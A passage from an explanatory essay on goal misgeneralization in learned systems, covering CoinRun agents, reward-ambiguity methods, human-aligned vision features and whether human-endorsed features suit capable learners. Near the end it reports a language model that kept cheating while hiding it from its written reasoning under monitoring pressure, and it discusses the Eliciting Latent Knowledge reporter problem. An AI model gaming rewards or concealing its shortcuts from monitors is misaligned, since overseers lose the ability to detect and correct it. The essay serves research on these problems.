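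The CoinRun agent's wrong goal is hard to identify because the two parts of its network learned different goals. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. It had learned something like "reach the wall". The actor, which chose the moves, had learned "move right". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

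### Seeing a feature and valuing it

Suppose we describe each moment of a CoinRun level by two facts: whether the agent is touching the coin and whether it is at the right end. In training, both are true when the agent gets its reward and both are false otherwise. Four reward rules fit this data: touching the coin, reaching the end, doing both at once, and doing either. The cow-and-camel example also had four rules left after the designer banned the invisible coat texture. Banning the background too would have left only the right one.

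A similar ban would not work here, because people can see and name both the coin and the wall, and the agent has to see walls to reach the coin. Hiding the end wall would not remove the goal "move right" either, since that goal is a direction and not part of the picture.

Marking the rewarded object does not settle the goal either. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A mask drawn around the original line would have contained both its colour and its shape.

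There are two kinds of ambiguity, one about which features a learner perceives and one about which it values. Adversarial training, gradient penalties and concept methods limit which features can affect a network's output. A classifier's output is its judgement, so these methods also limit which features can affect its judgement. An agent's output is an action, and a wall should affect the agent's actions as an obstacle even if the agent should not be trying to reach it.

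A designer could use a gradient penalty to mark the wall as irrelevant in a separate reward model, which only scores situations. That would restrict what the agent is rewarded for without restricting what it sees. But someone would first have to recognize the wall as a rival goal, and correcting the scores might not correct the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor can pursue the wrong goal even if its critic has learned the right one. Methods that train several hypotheses, such as DivDis, can address either kind of ambiguity, since the hypotheses can be reward functions as well as classifiers.

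Shah and colleagues give an example in which every feature is legitimate. An assistant that books flights learns Alice's preferences from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The last two rows of the table show how this affects a new choice.

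| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's pick) | −10 | 9 |
| First choice: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First choice: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: non-stop, night, cost 8 (Alice's pick) | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice: one stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice: one stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
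| New choice: non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights fit everything Alice has done, but the learned weights will make the assistant book the expensive night flight. Banning a feature cannot fix this, because Alice cares about all three features. Asking her to choose between the last two flights would rule out the learned weights.

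### Two candidate rewards and one human choice

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried this kind of question on the game itself. Several of them worked at Aligned AI, the company behind the ACE algorithm. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right end, and record which situations brought a reward.
2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps. The agent gets no reward information here.
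3. Use ACE to compare these images with the training record and produce two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Show a person an image that each candidate scores highly, and ask which one shows the real goal.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function to supply the rewards.

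They also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped the question and maximized the average of the two candidates. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 levels with random coin positions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing both rewards | 65.4% |
| Agent pursuing the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

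The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent with the chosen reward led the baseline by 16.2 percentage points, and its behaviour suggests that it was pursuing the coin. In one level, both trained agents jumped over the coin, but the agent with the chosen reward turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

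Still, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not report a score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear whether the misses came from a flawed reward function or a lack of skill. They also used a different scoring method from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. With 50,000 test levels, random variation in the levels sampled could shift each score by less than half a percentage point, but they report only one score per agent, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

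The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, because the ACE agents had extra practice in the new conditions. The person's choice gives the method one bit of reward information, although Armstrong and colleagues say it uses no new reward information. One bit is very little compared with the 2% remedy, which needs correct rewards on about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels.

The result is hard to check because ACE was proprietary and the paper does not explain how step 3 works. Daniels and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, later published the version of ACE described earlier, but they tested it on image and text classifiers. Shah and colleagues' replication confirms only that ordinary agents fail at CoinRun. CoinRun is also a single game with two obvious goals. In a richer environment, two candidate goals might not include the intended one.

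### Aligned AI's image benchmark

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, which the company also released. In the labelled photographs, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". The unlabelled photographs also include faces whose expression and word don't match. A method has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, with no input specifying that these are the two features.

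Neither classifier is wrong in itself. A designer who wants to recognize emotions needs the first, and one who wants to extract text needs the second. The choice was more obvious in another of the company's demonstrations. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm found a second hypothesis, and the two photographs on which the hypotheses disagreed most were enough to show that the second one detected tanks. Anyone would reject brightness as a sign of a tank, but whether to reject the word on a HappyFaces photograph depends on what the classifier is for.

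Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 on HappyFaces when the word and the facial expression did not match in one unlabelled photograph in ten. Two classifiers that had both learned to go by the word would average 0.75, because the word matches the expression in half the test photographs. One reader commented that the task resembles clustering. A learner could sort the photographs into four groups and find the two that also appear in the labelled data, which would leave only two ways to label the other groups. This would work when there are two cleanly separated features, but a real agent's situation could have many more.

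### Acting cautiously or asking a person

In CoinRun, an agent that pursued both rewards improved on the standard agent half as much as one that asked a person. It did that well partly because an agent can often go for both the coin and the end of the level. If it had time for only one, each would score 0.5 on average, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the coin.

Averaging is also not especially cautious. Suppose one action scores 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and another scores 0.4 under both. An agent that maximizes the average takes the first action, with an average of 0.5, and risks getting nothing. An agent that maximizes its worst case takes the second and gets 0.4 either way. If a third action scores 1 under the second reward, an agent that can ask which reward is right can get 1 either way, minus the penalty for asking.

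Shah and colleagues discuss a stricter kind of caution, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training data and defers to people wherever the functions disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may make the system too conservative, and that averaging the functions instead makes it depend heavily on how plausible the designer considered each one beforehand. In the cow-and-camel example, some of the 64 rules disagree about each of the six unseen kinds of photograph, so a system that required unanimity would defer on everything new. One well-chosen question can be more useful than many such deferrals if the system treats the answer as evidence about its goal and not just as a label for one photograph.

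Recent work on language models also uses several rewards, though often for other reasons. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same human preferences to score a language model's answers. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this variance may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores does not change how it ranks answers. But a designer who trained only one reward model would not see any of the variance.

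In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the different rewards represent people who want different things, so choosing one would leave the others unrepresented. Sets of two to four reward models often predicted the split in people's votes more accurately than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses competing rewards to make a model's answers more varied. In one test on mathematics problems, four reward functions each required a correct answer of a different length. Neither approach tries to find out which goal a designer meant.

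*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) narrows a space of possible reward functions each time a person answers a question about which of two behaviours is better. The method aims to guarantee an upper limit on the number of questions and to tolerate some wrong answers.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, looked at which questions a robot should ask. Imagine teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. You might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot models your reward for a movement $\xi$ as

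$$R_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, and $w$ says how much you care about each. The robot can already measure every feature, so only the weights are uncertain.

Their method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, treats the weights of the second as unknown and pushes the weights of the third towards zero. It then asks the person to compare the pair of movements that should be most informative. In simulations with one or two poorly taught features, it beat the standard way of choosing questions by an average of 13% after five questions.

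Merker and colleagues tested a version of their method that only suppressed the irrelevant features, which comes close to confining the robot to features a person would endorse. It did better than the standard method but worse than the full method, so much of the gain came from reconsidering how much the relevant features mattered.

In a study with 12 people, the robot also did better when it told them which feature it was unsure about. But in simulations with a single poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions about that feature and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. The method also needs a starting list of candidate features, and any mistake in sorting them carries over into the questions.

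### Finding levels that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reduces the ambiguity by changing the training levels instead of restricting features. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary will favour levels with the cheese somewhere else, and the mouse has to learn to find the cheese. In two of the paper's three environments, ordinary training could produce the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels separated it from the right one, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough everywhere. In the maze with cheese in the corner, the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% of such levels. They still failed in some other cases and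 need a reliable reward in the levels where the two goals conflict.

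## Whether more capable models use the features people use

Restricting a learner lowers its accuracy only if the features people reject would have helped it. If models rely more on the features people use as they become more capable, restrictions will lower accuracy only slightly and may become unnecessary. The loss in accuracy may grow with every gain in capability if models instead rely less on those features.

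Researchers have studied this question mainly in image models. When they say that a model resembles people, they can mean that it relies on the same regions of an image, judges the same things to be similar, makes the same errors, or has internal features that people can describe. A model can resemble people in one of these ways but not the others.

### Relying on the same regions

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the regions people find important. The maps came from two games in which a player marked the parts of a photograph that seemed most useful for recognizing the object. A partner saw only those parts and tried to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner was another person in Clicktionary, which covered 200 ImageNet photographs, and a neural network in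 ClickMe, which covered 196,499. A pixel's importance was the probability that a player clicked it.

The researchers made a map for each network from its input gradients and measured its rank correlation with the human map. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two random halves of the players, so an alignment score of 100% means that a network matches people as well as people match each other. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, and scores fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt was the most accurate (85.8%) but scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Only half of the networks scored higher than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

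In a second experiment, which did not depend on gradients, people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. The networks did the same task. More accurate networks again matched people less well, and BagNet33 matched them best.

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to use the human regions. The loss of their "neural harmonizer" is

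$$\lambda_1\sum_i\left\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\right\|_2 \;+\; \text{cross-entropy} \;+\; \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ reduces a map to the $i$-th of several resolutions, $z$ rescales it to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Because of the rescaling, nobody has to decide how large the gradients on relevant regions should be. The harmonizer matches their pattern and not their size. But a background whose gradient stays below the photograph's average incurs no penalty, so the network can still use it a little.

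Harmonizing a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, raised its alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by about 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. Adversarial training, by contrast, usually lowers accuracy. The harmonized networks also behaved more like people when they saw only part of an image, although they had not been trained to do so. This suggests that the harmonizer changed how the networks classify images and not just their gradients.

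The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence that the networks stopped using shortcuts, because shortcuts that work on ImageNet's training photographs also work on its test photographs. Fel and colleagues also did not harmonize the largest models, such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

They offer two explanations for the falling alignment. One is that the best networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, in which case confining them to the regions people use removes nothing of lasting value. The other is that these networks have found real evidence that people miss, in which case the restriction will do more harm as networks improve. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

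A later comparison, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), also found a decline. Alignment with the ClickMe maps peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The paper also reports that networks became better at predicting responses in a visual area of monkeys' brains until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then became worse. Both trends describe the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network.

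*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that alignment with the visual cortex keeps rising among high-accuracy models, though more slowly. It defines high accuracy as at least 40%, so this result may not contradict a reversal that begins near 70%. Brain activity is also only indirect evidence about which features people would endorse.

### Judging similarity alike

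A heat map shows where a model finds its evidence but not what it perceives there, as Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, points out. Similarity judgments reveal more about what a model perceives. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used them to train models with a method called AligNet:

1. Start with people's answers to the question of which of three photographs is the odd one out. An existing dataset, THINGS, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.
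2. Fit a linear transformation to the internal representation of SigLIP, a large image-and-text model, so that its choices match people's, including how uncertain people were.
3. Use this model as a teacher. Sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters, draw 10 million sets of three with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities.
4. Fine-tune a student model to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values.

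Leaving out a scaling constant, the probability that a model treats photographs $i$ and $j$ as the closest pair is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the dot product of their representations. A standard transformer placed lizards near some plants because of their texture, colour or background. Suppose $S$ is 2 for a lizard and a fern, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. The model then pairs the lizard with the fern 67% of the time, which makes the dog the odd one out. Training brings the lizard and the dog closer together until the fern is the odd one out.

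Muttenthaler and colleagues tested AligNet on new judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority before and after AligNet training. Random guessing would match the majority 33% of the time. ViT-S (small) and ViT-L (large) are transformers trained on ImageNet labels, while DINOv2 was trained on images without labels.

| | Three different categories | Three from one category | Two from one category, one from another |
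|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% → 67.1% | 51.3% → 58.9% | 92.2% → 93.8% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| One person, compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before AligNet, the larger transformer agreed with people less than the small one did in the first two columns. Afterwards it agreed slightly more than the small one in all three, so its size had not made it less able to represent things as people do.

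Part of the improvement came from the teacher, SigLIP, rather than the human judgments. For a medium-sized transformer, copying SigLIP without the human adjustment raised agreement on different categories from 36.1% to 56.2%, and the full method raised it to 67.7%. For DINOv2, copying the unadjusted teacher lowered agreement to 49.4%, so improvement required the human judgments.

AligNet usually made the models more accurate too. When models had to learn new classes from one labelled photograph per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved when the test photographs showed different subtypes from the training photographs, and rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A. However, the models came no closer to people's judgments of similarity among fruits, furniture or vegetables.

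This kind of training can affect goal ambiguity because it changes which rule is easiest to learn. In the two-feature example, equal weights on the animal and the background gave a cow on sand a 50% probability of being labeled "cow". Suppose similarity training makes differences between animals twice as large in the representation as differences between backgrounds. With the same total weight of 4, the animal gets 3.2 and the background 0.8, and the probability of "cow" rises to 92%. The background rule still fits the training data, but the learner now ends up with a rule that relies mostly on the animal.

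### Making the same errors

Goal ambiguity concerns the answers that models give on new inputs, and of the four comparisons only errors measure those answers directly. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 models with people who had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. One of their measures, error consistency, is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

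where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each 80% accurate would agree in this sense on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. A second measure checks whether they choose the same wrong answer.

The researchers grouped the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy, and excluded those that reduced people to guessing. Under mild distortion, vision transformers made less human-like errors than convolutional networks did, although they were typically more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers made more human-like errors than the convolutional networks. Models trained on both images and language did well in both conditions, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each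 other. The model families differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability or architecture.

Blur and noise make a cow harder to recognize but do not separate it from its usual background, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a model relies on the animal or the background. Error consistency would not help much on photographs that do separate them, such as photographs of cows on sand. If people recognize every cow in those photographs, κ is zero for any model that makes a mistake, however many it makes, so the model's accuracy would be more informative.

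### Having features people can describe

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can understand the features of six vision transformers. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders and showed people images that strongly activated each one. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

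On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71.0 for DINOv2. People's descriptions of these models' features also matched the images less well.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but they tested only six models, too few to establish this. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. Interpretability was negatively correlated with accuracy at classifying images and dividing them into regions, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.77, so the study could have missed a real trade-off. Interpretability had almost no correlation with performance on a third task, grouping the parts of an object.

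The study also suggests that models can resemble people in some ways but not others. The clarity of a model's features, measured by the clicking scores, correlated strongly with how much the model agreed with people about broad similarities (0.84), but only weakly with how much it used the same regions as people (0.14). Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet those descriptions agreed with each other least. This mismatch is a risk for methods such as SHIFT that depend on a person's interpretation of the features.

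Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 models. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represents every pair of 22,248 photographs, and approximated the resulting table $S$ by $WW^{\top}$. Each of the 50 columns of $W$ is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

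People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. How much a model had in common with the others was unrelated to its size or its accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of −0.04 across 101 models). This is indirect evidence that capability alone does not make features more or less describable, but it is better evidence than the six-model study. The least shared dimensions also contributed as much to a model's similarity judgments as the most shared ones, so the describable dimensions are only part of what a model represents.

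Training to match human similarity judgments increased feature sharing with people in eight of nine models. AligNet's student models copy a teacher model, so some of this increase may come from the teacher's own representation.

A shared, describable feature can still be a shortcut, as when an image classifier relies on grass to identify cows, but a good description helps a person recognize the shortcut and reject it.

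### Evidence from language models

Most of this evidence comes from image models, and it may not carry over to language models. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar weakness in representing broad relationships, because their training mostly rewards distinguishing between likely next words. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on only one small language model, so their results cannot show a trend across models.

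Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their odd-one-out test to two language models that also accept images. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority on 55.0% of the sets with three different categories, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3%, about as often as an individual person. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher on the other two kinds of set. The more capable model therefore judged more like people, the opposite of what happened with the larger ImageNet transformers before AligNet. But these are only two models, both now outdated, and a test with photographs reveals little about the features a language model uses when it reads text.

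## Whether human endorsement is the right standard for capable learners

Some models predict well from features that people cannot see, and a designer who restricts them to endorsed features gives up those predictions. The usual reason for accepting this loss is that people need to know in advance how a model will behave. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can foresee how a rule will treat new inputs only if they understand the features it uses.
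2. The main danger in a learned rule is that it will generalize in ways nobody foresaw.
3. Designers should therefore hold learners to features that people understand.

### Does foresight require understanding?

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, support the first premise. The networks in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) were trained on photographs from 284,335 patients and could tell men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* notes that clinicians are unaware of any distinct differences between the two.

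The model in that second paper was correct on 86.5% of test photographs from the same source as its training data, but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye clinic. Most of the drop came from patients with disease of the fovea, the small area that gives the sharpest vision, for whom accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% for healthy eyes. A doctor who knew that the model relied on the fovea could have predicted this. The researchers instead inferred the fovea's importance from the errors.

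The main objection is that people often predict things correctly without understanding them, and predict wrongly when they think they understand. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, includes the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Their mechanism was easy to understand, and doctors expected them to save lives after repeated heart attacks, but the drugs increased deaths from the problem they were meant to prevent.

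Human judgement would often fail the requirement too. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that people can tell a man's face from a woman's by combining many individually unreliable cues that they would struggle to put into words. We trust such judgements because they have a good record.

A weaker version of the premise remains. Tests can show how a model treats inputs similar to those tested, and understanding the model is most useful for inputs that differ from them.

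### Is unforeseen generalization the danger?

The second premise is right that nobody prepares for a failure they haven't foreseen. A hospital that has unknowingly trained a classifier to detect chest drains has no reason to check it on patients without them.

But the premise does not distinguish between what a system will do and what it will achieve. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can foresee losing without being able to foresee the program's moves. If they could foresee every move, they would play as well as the program. A designer who rules out all unforeseen behaviour rules out much of what makes a capable learner useful. Foreseen behaviour can also be harmful, as when a model uses a biased cue that everyone understands. The premise is more convincing if it concerns unforeseen goals and outcomes.

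Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion is weaker than it seems. Under the first premise, understanding is necessary for foresight but not sufficient. People understand coins and walls, but nobody could have told from the CoinRun training levels which of them the agent would pursue. People can also understand a feature without endorsing it, as when they reject grass as a sign of a cow, or endorse one without understanding it, as when many patients accept a blood test result without knowing what the test measures.

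### Signal, noise and artifact

A ban on features that humans cannot see does the most harm when those features are real evidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, "grue" means green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules are in the same version space, but they predict different colors for emeralds after that date.

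Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors make predictions. This is a good reason to expect endorsed features to generalize, since they have been useful in many environments over a long time. The argument applies much better to cows and grass than to retinas or protein folding, which our ancestors never had to predict. Buckner adds that Quine's defence was practical. Someone who accepts it should be willing to switch to other features if those predict better.

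Buckner warns against switching too quickly, because a useful feature can be an artifact, something introduced by the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, but there is no flare in the scene itself. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. If you approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 by adding up sine waves, the sum overshoots near the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but hardly shrinks it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but makes the signal look higher than it is.

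Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Those contrasts are real and affect which mates the birds choose. A feature that people cannot see is therefore not necessarily an artifact.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell whether a feature is an artifact. Researchers can work out which design choices produce which kinds of artifact, check whether very different methods find the same feature, and test whether changing the feature changes anything in the world.

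The retinal signal for sex does well on the second test. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a mixed population of hospital patients and found a weaker signal in photographs, with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC rose to 0.90 when they used optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in depth. A camera artifact would be unlikely to appear in both types of image. The models in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reached 0.95 for sex when they combined both eyes, though only 0.69 for smoking.

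Agreement between similar networks is weaker evidence, since they can agree because they share a weakness rather than because they have discovered something. The invisible image features described earlier do less well on this test because they were much less useful to networks trained without labels.

The third test would suit blood pressure, which the 2017 networks estimated to within about 11 points on average. Researchers could lower patients' blood pressure with drugs, take new photographs and see whether the estimates fell too. If the estimates fell, the networks would probably be measuring an effect of blood pressure and not just a trait common among people with high blood pressure.

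### Cues that people endorse by mistake

People also endorse bad features. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The review of explainability cites this belief as a theory that only clinical trials overturned. A model restricted to the surgeons' reasons would have made the same mistake, and its explanations would have reassured them.

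There is still some value in a model that thinks as its users do. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, study a person who makes the final decision with a model's advice. When confident, the person ignores the advice. When unsure, they follow it with a probability $r$, which equals the share of confident cases in which the model agreed with them. The team's error rate on the unsure cases is then

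$$r\,e_m + (1-r)\,e_h,$$

where $e_m$ is the model's error rate on those cases and $e_h$ is the person's.

Suppose a doctor is wrong in 40% of the unsure cases and the model in 10%. If the model always agrees with the doctor's confident judgements, $r$ is 1 and the team is wrong in 10% of the unsure cases. If the model contradicts 20% of those judgements, the team's error rate rises to 16%, even if the model is right every time it disagrees. Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to match people where they are confident and the other to be accurate where they are not. In tests with real data on people's accuracy and confidence, this improved team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model.

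The result depends on the assumption that nobody ever changes a confident judgement, which would make correcting one pointless. But a doctor who changes their mind after seeing good evidence would benefit from a system that disagrees with them, and a system that agrees to win their trust would hide that evidence.

### Rebuilding a banned cue

Banning one feature may do little if a learner can infer it from others. Suppose a clinic uses retinal photographs to decide which patients to send for heart tests. Many heart attacks in women are missing from its past records, so it bans sex as a basis for the decision and deletes patients' sex from the data. A learner might still infer sex from the photographs.

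Suppose the recorded risk is 10% for men and 4% for women, with equal numbers of each, and a model can infer sex correctly from the photograph 86.5% of the time. If it bases its estimates only on the inferred sex, it will estimate a risk of 9.2% for people it classifies as men and 4.8% for people it classifies as women. Deleting the sex column therefore reduces the difference from 6 percentage points to 4.4, a reduction of only about a quarter.

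Masking would not help much, because the 2017 networks used structures such as the optic disc and the blood vessels, and a doctor assessing the heart would want the model to use the vessels. Blocking an internal direction for sex has the problem of redundant encoding described earlier, and a more capable learner will probably find more ways to reconstruct the blocked information.

It is also hard to tell whether the ban has worked. If men have more damaged vessels, a model that measures only damage will still give them higher scores, so the clinic can't demand that scores be unrelated to sex. It could require equal scores for men and women with equally damaged vessels, but it would then need to measure the damage independently and record each patient's sex.

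### Concepts with no exact counterpart

In the cases so far, the model has had some internal counterpart to the endorsed concept. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider what happens if people can't be sure of that. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its designers train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where people know the answer.

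Two reporters fit the cases people have labeled. One translates the system's information about the vault, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images. They disagree only when the person would be wrong, for example because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish them, since people label only the cases they can judge.

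The clinic faces this problem if it uses doctors' diagnoses as training labels. Those labels fit "this patient has heart disease" and "a doctor would say that this patient has heart disease" equally well. Only the first is true of patients whose disease doctors miss, and a hidden retinal feature could help those patients most.

A learner's features may not translate into human concepts. A learner might represent what doctors call heart failure as several processes, some of which also occur in kidney disease, and have no single variable for heart failure. People would then have to decide which combinations of these processes count as heart failure. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they don't need to show that such a mismatch is likely.

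The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects a better match between human concepts and learned ones. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has three parts: most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. For example, a gas has too many molecules to track individually, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict how it pushes a piston, so any learner that has to predict the piston has a reason to represent temperature and pressure.

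Chess provides evidence for both sides. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. However, the program may not use the concepts that researchers can predict in this way. Several of the same researchers later found knowledge in the program that human games lacked. The overlap between human knowledge and the program's is therefore large but incomplete, even though both play on the same board by the same rules.

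If Wentworth is right, it should become easier for designers to point to the concepts they want to ban or permit. Goal ambiguity would remain, because grass is as natural an abstraction as a cow.

### Suppressing the signs of a feature

All these restrictions depend on some sign that the learner is using a feature, and training may change that sign without changing the use. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that went unmentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

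The analogy with gradient penalties holds in one respect. In both cases, training penalizes an indicator that some models can improve without giving up the shortcut. The curved rule in the two-feature example did this by being flat at the training points.

The comparison with language models fails in two other respects. A gradient measures how the network's output changes with its input, so making it small everywhere removes the dependence, whereas a language model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it. Cheating also presumably earned the language model reward that honest work did not, but a classifier gives up no accuracy by switching from the grass to the cow if both predict every label. Concealment is probably more likely where the permitted features are less predictive than the banned ones, as with the colour photographs of leaves, where no penalty made the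 network ignore the background.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

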